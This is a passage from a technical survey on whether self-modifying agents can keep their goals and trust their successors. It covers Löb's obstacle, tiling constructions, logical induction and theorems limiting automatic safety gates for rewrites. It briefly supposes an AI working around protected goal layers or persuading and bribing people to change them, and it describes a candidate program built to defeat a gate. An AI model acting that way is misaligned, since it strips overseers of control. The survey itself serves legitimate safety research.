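In the first version, the agent cannot change the metagoal or the measure of distance. Later versions let it change both, as long as those changes also shrink. For goals that keep changing, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists under weaker conditions but not that it is unique, and gives no method for finding it. He suggests that an agent might let its goals evolve when this seems manageable and return to keeping them stable when too much is uncertain.

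Goertzel allows these changes because he doubts that a protected layer would stay fixed. He expects the adaptable parts of a human-level system to work around the fixed ones, and thinks the system might persuade or bribe people to change them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* instead gives its agents five layers of goals, with an unchangeable safety constitution at the top. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but never override it. The agent may adopt small, reversible goals by itself, but needs its owner's approval to change its founding mission.

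Goertzel's objection is stronger for a system that can negotiate with its operators than for a robot that only tunes its learning rate. The objection also applies to his own first version, which relies on a metagoal that the agent cannot change. The later versions avoid this inconsistency, but their protection against a bad metagoal is a rule that the agent can gradually rewrite.

Any test of whether the agent keeps its goal needs a way to measure the distance between the old goal and the new one. If a robot's goal is stated as two weights, the designers can subtract the old weights from the new ones. For a trained network, they could compare how the old and new versions behave on a fixed set of parcels, but a distance of zero would mean only that the two versions handled those parcels the same way, and they might still treat a damaged battery differently.

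## Whether an agent can prove that its successor is trustworthy

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that an agent foresees how each modification will change its later behaviour. An agent that builds a more capable successor usually can't do this, because predicting the successor's every decision would require the ability it hopes to gain. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what such an agent could still prove. A design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation.

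### Judging a successor without predicting it

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but the paper *Vingean reflection* points out that they could still be confident it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched through possible games. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is this kind of reasoning about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict, especially a system much like the reasoner. The agent's proof may include the general claim that every action its successor takes will be safe, but it may not rely on a list of those actions.

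*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the agent to an employer who can design every detail of an employee but will be much less intelligent than that employee. The agent needs a reason to trust its successor even if the successor is the same robot an hour later, because an agent's future self is just another part of its environment. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list Vingean reflection as a separate topic in their research agenda, alongside world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty.

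### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let Prov(*P*) be the statement "*T* proves *P*". Since proofs are strings of symbols and arithmetic can encode strings as numbers, *T* can express Prov(*P*) and reason about it. If *T* is sound, everything it proves is true, so Prov(*P*) → *P* holds for every *P*. One might expect *T* to prove this about itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it almost never can:

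if *T* proves Prov(*P*) → *P*, then *T* already proves *P*

The argument uses three facts about *T*. First, if *T* proves *P*, it can also prove that it does, by checking the proof. Second, *T* proves that whenever *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" are theorems of *T*, so is *Q*. Third, *T* can prove the first fact about itself, so it proves Prov(*P*) → Prov(Prov(*P*)).

Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to "Prov(*L*) → *P*". Suppose that *T* proves Prov(*P*) → *P*.

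1. Reasoning inside *T*, assume Prov(*L*). Then *T* proves "Prov(*L*) → *P*", because that is equivalent to *L*.
2. *T* also proves Prov(*L*), by the third fact. Putting the two together, *T* proves *P*.
3. By the supposition, *P* follows. So *T* has established Prov(*L*) → *P*.
4. But that is *L* itself. So *T* proves *L*, and therefore also Prov(*L*).
5. From steps 3 and 4, *T* proves *P*.

If *P* is "0 = 1", the supposition means that *T* proves its own consistency, and the conclusion is that *T* proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

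### How the theorem blocks approval

Let *G*(*b*) mean that action *b* crushes no parcel, and suppose the warehouse robot takes an action *b* only if *T* proves *G*(*b*). The robot designs a successor with the same policy and a better learning-rate rule. Building the successor is itself an action, so the robot can build it only if *T* proves that nothing the successor does will crush a parcel.

The robot can read the successor's code, so it can prove that whenever the successor does *b*, *T* proves *G*(*b*). To conclude that *G*(*b*) is true, it also needs Prov(*G*(*b*)) → *G*(*b*) for actions it has not identified. If *T* proved this implication for every action, then by Löb's theorem *T* would prove every action harmless, even harmful ones such as pushing a shelf over. So the robot can approve only decisions it has already checked itself, which removes most of the reason for having a cleverer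 successor.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes how odd this is even when the second machine cannot act. Suppose the robot builds an assistant that only searches for proofs in *T*, and the assistant reports that it has proved *G*(*b*) for some *b*. The robot knows that the assistant never makes a mistake, but it can conclude only that *G*(*b*) is provable. Before acting, the robot has to get the proof and check every line, although it knows the proof will pass. The same problem arises without an assistant if the robot can prove that a proof exists but the proof is too long to write down.

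### Trust that runs out

The obvious fix is to give the robot a stronger theory. Let *T*₀ be the original theory, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms saying that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. A robot that reasons in *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₀, because *T*₁ lets it conclude that whatever the successor proves is true.

That successor can't approve another one like itself. A robot that starts with *T*₄₀ can make 40 rewrites, each of which moves it down one level, and the last version can't approve even an exact copy of itself. A robot that starts with a theory containing all the numbered ones can approve a successor at any level, but it has to pick a specific level, such as 1,000, and each later rewrite moves down one level from there.

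For a robot with a limited working life, though, the countdown may be adequate. A short program can describe the axioms of *T* at level one billion, which is enough for one approval per second for about 32 years. The theorems lost on the way down mostly concern the reliability of weaker theories, and few questions about parcels depend on them. The method also gives the robot a rule for accepting a successor, which must reason at a lower level and pass every other check. But every "improved" version must have weaker powers of proof than the one before, for reasons unrelated to the warehouse, and the method does not work for an agent with no planned end date.

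### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways for agents to keep approving successors forever. Herreshoff's uses an endless series of theories. Theory *n* includes the statement that theory *n* + 1 is sound unless the number *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Without this exception, the whole series would be inconsistent. An agent using theory *n* can check by calculation that *n* encodes no such proof, and then approve a successor that uses theory *n* + 1.

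The series is consistent if ZFC is, but its theories are not sound. A variant of Löb's argument shows that each theory proves that ZFC contains a contradiction, which would end the series. Almost every mathematician believes this is false. An agent that used one of these theories would reason normally about nearly everything, but it would hold one false belief about how long its line of successors will last.

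The false belief can affect what the agent does. Suppose a robot must inspect the warehouse's sprinklers at some point, and each robot may put off the inspection if it can prove that a later one will do it. The first robot reasons that its successor will either inspect the sprinklers or have a proof that a still later robot will. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that the inspection will happen either way and puts it off. Every successor reasons the same way, so no robot ever inspects the sprinklers. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. It shows that an agent can trust its successors too much as well as too little.

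Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, to the theory. The trust axioms are slightly weaker than soundness. If κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the axioms imply that the statement is true of κ − 1. The agent also has to prove only that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps, rather than that nothing will ever go wrong.

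The robot can now approve a successor with exactly the same theory. The successor will act only if it proves that the κ steps after it takes over are safe. By the trust axioms, the robot concludes that κ − 1 of those steps are safe. It checks the present step directly, which completes the κ steps it had to prove safe. The axioms are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for, because they are trivial when κ is 0, and if they hold for one number they hold for the next.

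*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent can always approve another successor, because it never learns anything about κ. It therefore doesn't have to conclude that its line of successors must end once κ runs out. However, the method only works for some kinds of goal. It works for "No parcel gets crushed in the next κ steps", since safety for κ steps includes safety for κ − 1. It doesn't work for "Someone will eventually inspect the sprinklers", because the trust axioms lose a step that nothing restores, and so the method also avoids the procrastination paradox. For goals about avoiding harm, it yields a rule that a proof-based agent could follow, though the robot would still need true axioms about parcels and floors, as a Gödel machine would.

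### Licences to act

Weaver leaves the agent's theory, *T*, unable to prove its own soundness and changes when the agent may act. In the simplest version, "*T* proves *A*" permits any action that *A* permits, so the agent can act on its assistant's report that *T* proves *A* without checking the proof. But the agent might prove only that either *A* is true or *T* proves *A*. That statement doesn't permit the action, even though either half alone would.

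To cover such cases, Weaver adds a predicate □*A*, "*A* is assertible", meaning roughly that *A* has a perfect justification. His logic has a rule for inferring □*A* from *A*, but none for inferring *A* from □*A*, because such a rule would assume that all justifications are sound, including those that use the rule itself. The logic also drops the assumption that a statement involving □ must be either true or false.

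The extended theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. This is close to proving its own soundness, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the agent can't infer *A* from □*A*. Weaver then adds the "box rule", under which proving □*A* permits any action that proving *A* would permit. In the awkward case above, □*A* follows from either *A* or "*T* proves *A*", so the robot may act.

Someone still has to justify the box rule. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetical theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false statement of arithmetic, nor that such a statement is assertible, nor that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. Assuming only that the original theory is consistent would not be enough. Weaver gives an example of a consistent but unsound theory whose extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. People can accept the soundness proof from outside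 the system, but the robot can't derive from it that assertible statements are true.

Weaver's simplest suggestion for a self-modifying agent is to let the new part plan but not act. The agent could rewrite its planner as often as it liked, while a fixed controller carried out only plans for which the planner had proved the required statement. The controller would only have to accept particular theorems, not the planner's judgement in general. This rule is usable, and it amounts to a protected layer around the part that acts. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin makes a related proposal for programs that change themselves while running. Requiring a proof for every modification makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system.

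Letting the successor act independently is much harder. Weaver lets agent *i* act if it can prove that the act makes the goal assertible κ*ᵢ* times over, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent knows that the second will act only if it proves that its act makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over. Because theorems are assertible, the first agent can add one more level of assertibility, which gives the κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ levels it needs to act.

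Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so no ordinary numbers satisfy all of these equations. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and large enough numbers satisfy those. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution. He also assumes, without proof, that his two main theorems carry over to the theory with the κ symbols.

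### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

Löb's argument applies to beliefs as well as proofs if an agent's beliefs obey similar rules. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions: the agent can consider self-referring sentences, it believes the logical consequences of its beliefs, it believes every theorem of its logic, and when it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. The most common logics of belief and knowledge meet all four. They also require the agent's beliefs to be consistent, and adding this requirement to the four conditions leads to a contradiction.

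Ahrenbach replaces the fourth condition with the requirement that the agent believes a statement only if it regards it as possible that it knows the statement. This requirement is too weak for Löb's argument to work. If the agent instead had to believe that all its beliefs were knowledge, the fourth condition would follow and the problem would return. Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the resulting logic or in a slightly weaker one.

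The change does not help an agent that believes exactly what it can prove from a fixed list of axioms including arithmetic. Such an agent automatically meets the fourth condition, because it can always check its own proofs. The new logics also contain no rule about successors or rewrites, so they don't specify when to believe a successor's conclusions.

For knowledge, both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Together these lead to a contradiction if a sentence *S* is equivalent to "the agent does not know *S*". If the agent knew *S*, then *S* would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know *S*. That proves *S*, so by the rule the agent knows *S*. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this "knower paradox" in 1960, and it does not use the condition Ahrenbach removed. The new logics therefore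 seem safe for beliefs, but for knowledge they would have to exclude some of the self-referring sentences they were meant to handle.

### The Gödel machine's exposure

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions. A Gödel machine faces this problem whenever a rewrite leaves a proof searcher running, because the value of that rewrite then depends on the rewrites the searcher will make later. The machine can prove that the searcher will make each one only after finding a proof from the machine's axioms. But to conclude in general that these rewrites are gains, the machine has to assume that what its axioms prove is true.

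The problem affects even the faster search subroutine that Schmidhuber expects to be easy to justify. With a faster searcher, the machine reaches its later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. If the axioms were wrong about the warehouse, it would reach bad rewrites sooner. The machine has to rule this out or find a proof that avoids the question, for example by showing that the time saved earns enough reward before any later rewrite could matter.

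If a rewrite deletes the part of the machine that searches for proofs, there will be no later proofs to trust. This may make the value of switching easier to calculate, although the machine still has to put an upper limit on what it could gain by continuing to search. If it could justify only this kind of rewrite, it would improve itself only once.

None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which is a proof about the machine by someone who assumes that the machine's axioms are reliable. The designers may know that every rewrite will be an improvement, even though the machine can't use that fact. They could help by starting it on a higher level of the countdown or by restating its utility in terms of κ. Either change would alter what the machine has to prove, so the designers would need to show that a useful target theorem still follows.

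### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that is only 99% confident in its successor does not assert that every theorem is true, so perhaps it can avoid Löb's theorem. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász investigated a first step in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They looked for a way to assign a probability *P*(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about *P*, that satisfies a reflection principle:

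if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1

An agent with such a *P* is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, but not exactly. This uncertainty prevents paradoxes. For example, let *L* be a sentence equivalent to "*P*(*L*) is less than 0.5". If *P*(*L*) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5, and so certain of *L*, which would make *P*(*L*) equal to 1. If *P*(*L*) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that *L* was false, which would make *P*(*L*) equal to 0. If *P*(*L*) is exactly 0.5, the agent is certain that the value is close to 0.5 but not that it is below 0.5 or that it isn't, so no contradiction arises.

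They proved that such a *P* exists, but no program can compute it, because *P* gives a probability of 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and the probabilities of all sentences are perfectly consistent with one another. The principle also concerns the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that a different agent's confident conclusions are usually true, so it gives no rule for accepting a successor.

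Logical induction is computable, though extremely slow. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) designed it as a market in which simple programs trade bets on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Nobody in the market can make unlimited money at limited risk by exploiting a pattern in the prices. From this they derived a self-trust property. If *P*ₙ is the inductor's probability on day *n* and *m* is some later day, then for large *n*, roughly,

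*P*ₙ(φ, given that *P*ₘ(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*

Suppose the robot now thinks a calculation about its grip is 60% likely to give a safe answer. If it learned that another month of thought would raise its estimate above 90%, it should raise its estimate to at least 90% now. It thus defers to its later self without knowing what that self will conclude, as Vingean reflection requires.

But the later self is the same algorithm after more computation, so the property does not cover a robot that has replaced the algorithm. It also holds only in the limit, with no guarantee of when the robot may rely on it, and it concerns beliefs rather than actions. An agent learns little about the consequences of actions it never takes, which include most rewrites.

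Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) reports a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Over a fixed number of steps, such an agent comes to prefer its own choices to those of another procedure, provided that it can quickly work out the other procedure's choices and that those choices don't depend on the agent's own future probabilities. These conditions exclude most successors worth building. An earlier approach used "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that let a program foresee the output of any program, including itself. Demski objects that no such device seems feasible, and that it is easy to trust someone when you can foresee everything they will do.

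### Tiling results from 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace logical proof with expected utility maximisation as the agent's standard for action. An earlier version of the agent trusts a later one if the earlier version does not prefer to modify the later one. They rely on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and add positive results, which Armstrong did not supply.

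The agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its present situation. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. To compare policies, Demski and colleagues replace every self-modification with an action that looks identical from outside. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron is replaced by one that pretends to use the iron and then behaves as the rewired robot would. They assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour, so no self-modifying policy can be worth more than the matching policy without modifications, and the theorem follows directly.

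Demski and colleagues admit that the proof gives little insight into trust. The agent settles every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later version whose choices it can't predict. In the other version of the theory, the agent decides one situation at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again, knowing which attempt it is making. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above two-thirds, it expects more money from choosing red, even though two greens would earn more than two reds.

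Such an agent might gain by rewriting itself into the first version. Demski and colleagues therefore need an assumption that rules out coordination failures. They call their first one "bold and unjustifiable" because the agent more or less assumes that its own decisions are good. They then replace it with narrower assumptions, including that each self-modification changes exactly one decision, whereas a new learning-rate rule would change many.

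The fairness assumption may also fail in practice. An insurer might charge less for a robot with a verified controller than for one that behaves identically without it. A robot without one would then have a reason to change its controller even if its behaviour stayed the same.

The narrower theorem also requires a logically omniscient agent, one that already knows every consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) relaxes this requirement by letting the agent make errors in its estimates, and shows that these errors add to the final bound without growing. As the agent learns, its average preference for modifying itself shrinks towards zero. One version of the result assumes that the probabilities of the agent's choices in different situations are independent. Others assume a weaker condition or require the agent to keep exploring.

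A guarantee that holds only on average over time can still allow a harmful rewrite. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers such a rewrite in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round 10,000 it has made this mistake in 100 rounds, or 1% of them, and the share keeps falling towards zero. But if the agent can act on that preference, a single such round could be enough to replace the agent permanently.

The 2025 paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain. *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which lets every action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. That fits a robot whose network might be damaged by any collision, and Demski calls it an incremental improvement. These results identify conditions under which an agent would not want to change itself, but they don't give designers a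 test to apply to a particular candidate. Demski expects it will be a long time before they can offer practical advice that isn't obvious.

### Trust based on a track record

One objection is that Löb's theorem is an obstacle only if we demand proof. People trust colleagues, and engineers trust new software, without proving that anybody's reasoning is sound. Similarly, a statistical gate can accept a successor because it did better on new parcels, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. Researchers in the field partly agree. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but used proofs because they had no better formal model of abstract reasoning. In a comment on his 2024 proposal, Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results can be strong enough and require solutions that look less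 suspicious.

The usual reply is that a track record covers only situations like those in it. If a successor makes 1,000 test decisions without a serious mistake, but none of them is about whether to approve a further successor, the test provides almost no evidence about how well it would make that decision. That decision matters most for recursive self-improvement, and each new version has to make it about candidates that no earlier version could have produced.

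The page *Abram Demski*, from the research training programme MATS, gives his argument that intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise be robust. A falling parcel behaves the same way whether or not anyone has measured its speed, but a successor that can plan might find a shortcut through a fire exit that no earlier robot considered. A long record of robots staying out of fire exits would not have predicted this.

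The reply is a good reason to want an argument about how the successor reasons, but it does not show that this argument must be a proof in the successor's own theory. Designers can test the successor's approvals by giving it faulty candidates, including kinds that earlier versions never saw, and can keep the final decision in a protected layer until the successor has a longer track record. An agent that relies on such tests still has to trust its method of drawing conclusions from them. If a rewrite changes that method, the old test results can't settle whether to believe the new method's conclusions.

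## Whether any automatic test can pass good rewrites and stop bad ones

An ideal automatic test would always give a result without human help, and would be both complete (accepting every good rewrite) and sound (rejecting all others). Either property is easy to achieve alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Whether one test can have both depends on which rewrites it may be given, how much evidence it can gather and how long the agent keeps changing.

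### A candidate that contradicts the gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate that always halts is both sound and complete if any program can be a candidate. In their proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the incumbent.

Suppose the incumbent outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proposer writes a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

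1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and on its own code.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that a candidate can run the gate on its own code and base its output on the verdict. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The candidate does not change when the agent installs it, and the gate's verdict on it never varies, so the gate is wrong about a fixed program.

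For the warehouse robot, the candidate could be a learning rule that runs the gate on itself, then sets η to 0.01 if the gate rejects it and to 0 if the gate accepts it. With η at 0, the robot would never learn again. The designers could add an exception for this rule, but that would create a new gate, and the same method would produce a rule that defeats that gate too.

The recipe works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as programs don't all score the same. The gate must also halt. If it ran forever on the candidate, the candidate would also run forever and score 0, so the gate would be right not to accept it.

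### Search, coin flips and secrecy

Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can read a proposer's code and always return an improvement from the proposer's list when the list contains one. Searching for one improvement instead of judging every candidate therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Their proof uses a proposer that lists one candidate followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The candidate outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 if not. Finding an improvement in such a list amounts to judging its first entry, so this result follows from the first theorem in a few lines.

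Even a gate that flips coins cannot always halt and be right about each candidate with probability at least two thirds. If one could, there would be only finitely many sequences of flips it could make before halting on a given candidate. An ordinary program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts the candidate, and accept it if that probability is at least a half. This program would be sound and complete, which the first theorem rules out.

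Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder for the proposer to write, but the candidate still exists. The proposer can also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program guaranteed to halt. They don't show whether a person would judge rewrites any better.

### What a time limit restores

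The guarantees hold again if the designers limit everything in advance. In the bounded version, an answer counts only if a program gives it within *T* steps, and the proposer has a limited time to produce a limited number of candidates. The gate can then run each candidate for *T* steps and return the first one that beats the incumbent. It always halts, returns only candidates that raise the bounded score, and finds one if the list contains any. The troublesome candidate no longer works because running this gate takes more than *T* steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

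This gate is slow, and that may be unavoidable. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers programs that must never take a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, within a time limit. A program could run the gate on its own code and open the safe only if the gate approves. If the gate answers early, the program has time to make the answer wrong. A gate that is always right must therefore spend about the whole time limit on some programs, so in the worst case it is hardly faster than running the program in a sandbox.

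The bounded guarantee also covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score but lower the true one. Suppose the robot can eventually handle all ten kinds of parcel, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each rewrite makes it fast enough to pass the test on one kind but unable to handle another.

| Rewrites so far | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
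|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five rewrites meet the gate's standard, so it accepts them, but the robot loses half of its abilities. None of the rewrites refers to the gate or is designed to fool it. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting periodically with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss if the slow answers arrive within that limit.

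### How much is new since Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem, since "scores higher than the incumbent" is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour once the incumbent is fixed. They say they add an explicit candidate on which the gate fails, the result about search, and the conditions under which guarantees become possible again.

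The explicit candidate adds less than it seems to, since a textbook proof of Rice's theorem uses the same trick, and the search result follows from the first theorem. The bounded gate and the chain of harmful updates add more, although neither is mathematically difficult. They show that a time limit removes the logical obstacle but not the ordinary problem that a score can miss something.

The proof checker Lean has verified the first theorem, the search theorem and the bounded recovery. The Lean proofs do not cover the result on coin-flipping gates or the chain of harmful updates, but both arguments are short enough to check by hand.

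### Finite risk and endless acceptance

A gate could also fail gradually, through errors that build up over a long series of rewrites. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite without eventually bringing the agent to a halt. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts candidate *n* if it is unsafe, and *a*ₙ the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

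- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite;
- *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … is infinite.

If the gate's errors are independent, the first condition leaves a positive chance that the agent never adopts an unsafe rewrite. The second condition means that accepted rewrites never run out. "Good" here means only safe, so a harmless rewrite that achieves nothing still counts.

Suppose the gate reduces each candidate to some measurements *x*. Let *P*⁺ be the distribution of *x* for safe candidates and *P*⁻ the distribution for unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio *L*(*x*) is how much more likely a safe candidate is to produce *x* than an unsafe one. Scrivens assumes that the distributions overlap, so that unsafe candidates can produce any measurements that safe ones can. If the gate accepts whenever *x* falls in a region *A*, then

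δ = *P*⁻(*A*) and *a* = ∫ over *A* of *L* d*P*⁻

Hölder's inequality limits the integral of a product of two functions. Applied to *L* and to the function that is 1 inside *A* and 0 outside it, the inequality gives, for any α above 1,

*a* ≤ (∫ *L*^α d*P*⁻)^(1/α) × *P*⁻(*A*)^(1 − 1/α) = *C* × δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α

*C* depends on how different the two distributions are, but not on the gate. So a gate that pushes δ towards zero also pushes *a* towards zero. If δₙ is at most *c*/*n*ᵖ with *p* above 1, then *a*ₙ is at most *C* × *c*^β/*n*^(*p*β). These upper bounds have a finite sum if *p*β is above 1, which is true for any α above *p*/(*p* − 1). The second condition therefore fails as long as *C* is finite for such an α.

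Suppose the measurement is a single number that follows one bell curve for safe candidates and another for unsafe ones, with centres one standard deviation apart, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1. With α = 3, *C* is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. If the gate divides a 5% lifetime budget so that attempt *n* gets 0.05/(*n*(*n* + 1)), the limits on *a*ₙ add up to less than 1.4. Even if every candidate were safe, the gate would accept fewer than two on average, no matter how many it tested.

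The impossibility does not hold for some finite budgets. If δₙ is 1/(*n* × (ln *n*)²) from the third candidate onwards, the total risk is finite, but δₙ falls so slowly that the limits on *a*ₙ have an infinite sum. With the two bell curves, the best gate then meets both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges this exception but thinks the faster schedules are the ones that matter in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply if the measurements separate safe candidates from unsafe ones perfectly, and it may not apply if the agent chooses from a discrete set of changes, such as edits to its code.

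### The ceiling after a million steps

For a fixed number of steps there is an exact ceiling, whatever the schedule. With *N* steps, a total risk of *B* and a separation of Δ between the bell curves, the best possible gate accepts on average

*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

safe candidates, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. Spreading the risk evenly is best because each extra bit of risk buys less additional acceptance than the one before.

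With a million steps, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, the error allowed per step is one in a million, which corresponds to −4.75 on the bell curve. Adding the separation gives −3.75, and the probability of falling below that is 0.0087%. The best gate therefore accepts about 87 safe rewrites out of a million. With 100 steps and the same total risk, it would accept about nine, so 10,000 times as many candidates produce less than ten times as many acceptances.

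The gate accepts 87 safe rewrites if every candidate is safe, while a total risk of 1 means one expected false acceptance if every candidate is unsafe. If half the candidates are safe, the gate accepts about 44 safe rewrites and, on average, 0.5 unsafe ones.

The ceiling also assumes that the gate can't improve its measurements. Suppose the bell curves overlap only because each trial of a candidate is noisy. Averaging *m* independent trials multiplies the separation by √*m*, so 23 trials per candidate raise it to about 4.8. At the same total risk, the best gate then accepts about 52% of safe rewrites, or 517,000 instead of 87. More trials wouldn't help if the measurements left out whatever makes a rewrite unsafe, for example if every trial used sturdy parcels and the rewrite damaged only fragile ones.

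The supporting experiments are weaker than the theorem. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, trained 18 classifiers to judge changes to a small simulated controller, and none met both conditions. But most kept making errors at a roughly constant rate, so their total risk would have grown without limit however well they separated safe from unsafe changes. The experiment did not test how many safe changes a gate could accept while tightening its threshold at every step.

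### Accepting only changes within a safe distance

Scrivens argues that a gate can escape the ceiling by accepting only changes that it can prove are small enough to be safe. An expensive check first establishes that the current version is safe with some margin *m*. Let *L* now be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts any version whose parameters lie within a distance

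*r* = *m*/*L*

of the checked version. Suppose the robot's arm stays at least 3 cm from the shelves on every tested route, and a parameter change of length 1 moves the arm by at most 10 cm. A change shorter than 0.3 then moves the arm by less than 3 cm, so it can't cause a collision on those routes. The gate only has to measure the length of the change, and it makes no false acceptances if *L* is correct.

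This gate does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem applies only when the gate works from measurements on which safe and unsafe versions overlap. A version's parameters determine whether it is safe, so a gate that uses all of them faces no overlap. Scrivens's explanation, that verification differs from classification, is not quite right, because checking a distance is also a yes-or-no rule. The check succeeds because someone has already found a region that contains no unsafe versions.

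Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing a small add-on with 147,456 parameters. A changed version counted as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original value. All 50 changes tested inside the permitted distance were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The reported acceptance rate for safe changes, 35.2%, is the 50 inside that distance divided by all 142 safe changes. This rate depends on how many changes Scrivens chose to test inside and outside the permitted distance, and a proposer would produce a different mix.

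The safety guarantee for GPT-2 depends on an estimate of *L*, which Scrivens made from random changes and then multiplied by five. The formula would have permitted a distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the add-on's parameter vector. The eight unsafe changes all lay beyond 1.5 times the capped distance. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimate of *L* was too low and only the cap kept the gate safe. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens derived *L* mathematically, so their guarantee covers every tested scenario without relying on an estimate.

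The headline comparison is between a ceiling of 87 for the classifiers and 500,000 for the distance check. The 500,000 assumes that the distance check accepts half of one million changes, which requires a proposer that makes very small ones. In the experiments with a 240-parameter controller, the changes suited to the distance check were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. At the larger size, the distance check would accept fewer than one change in a million. The classifiers would do little better at that size, because the largest separation that Scrivens measured in three simulated robots was 0.091, which lowers their ceiling from 87 to about 1.6.

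In one run with small changes, the distance check accepted all 500 proposals and all were safe, so a check that accepted everything would have done just as well.

### From one safe region to the next

A gate with one permitted region can accept changes forever without letting the robot get more than 0.3 from its starting version. The gate meets Scrivens's second condition, but the robot may soon stop improving. To move beyond the region, the agent has to repeat the resource-intensive check on a new version and draw a new region around it.

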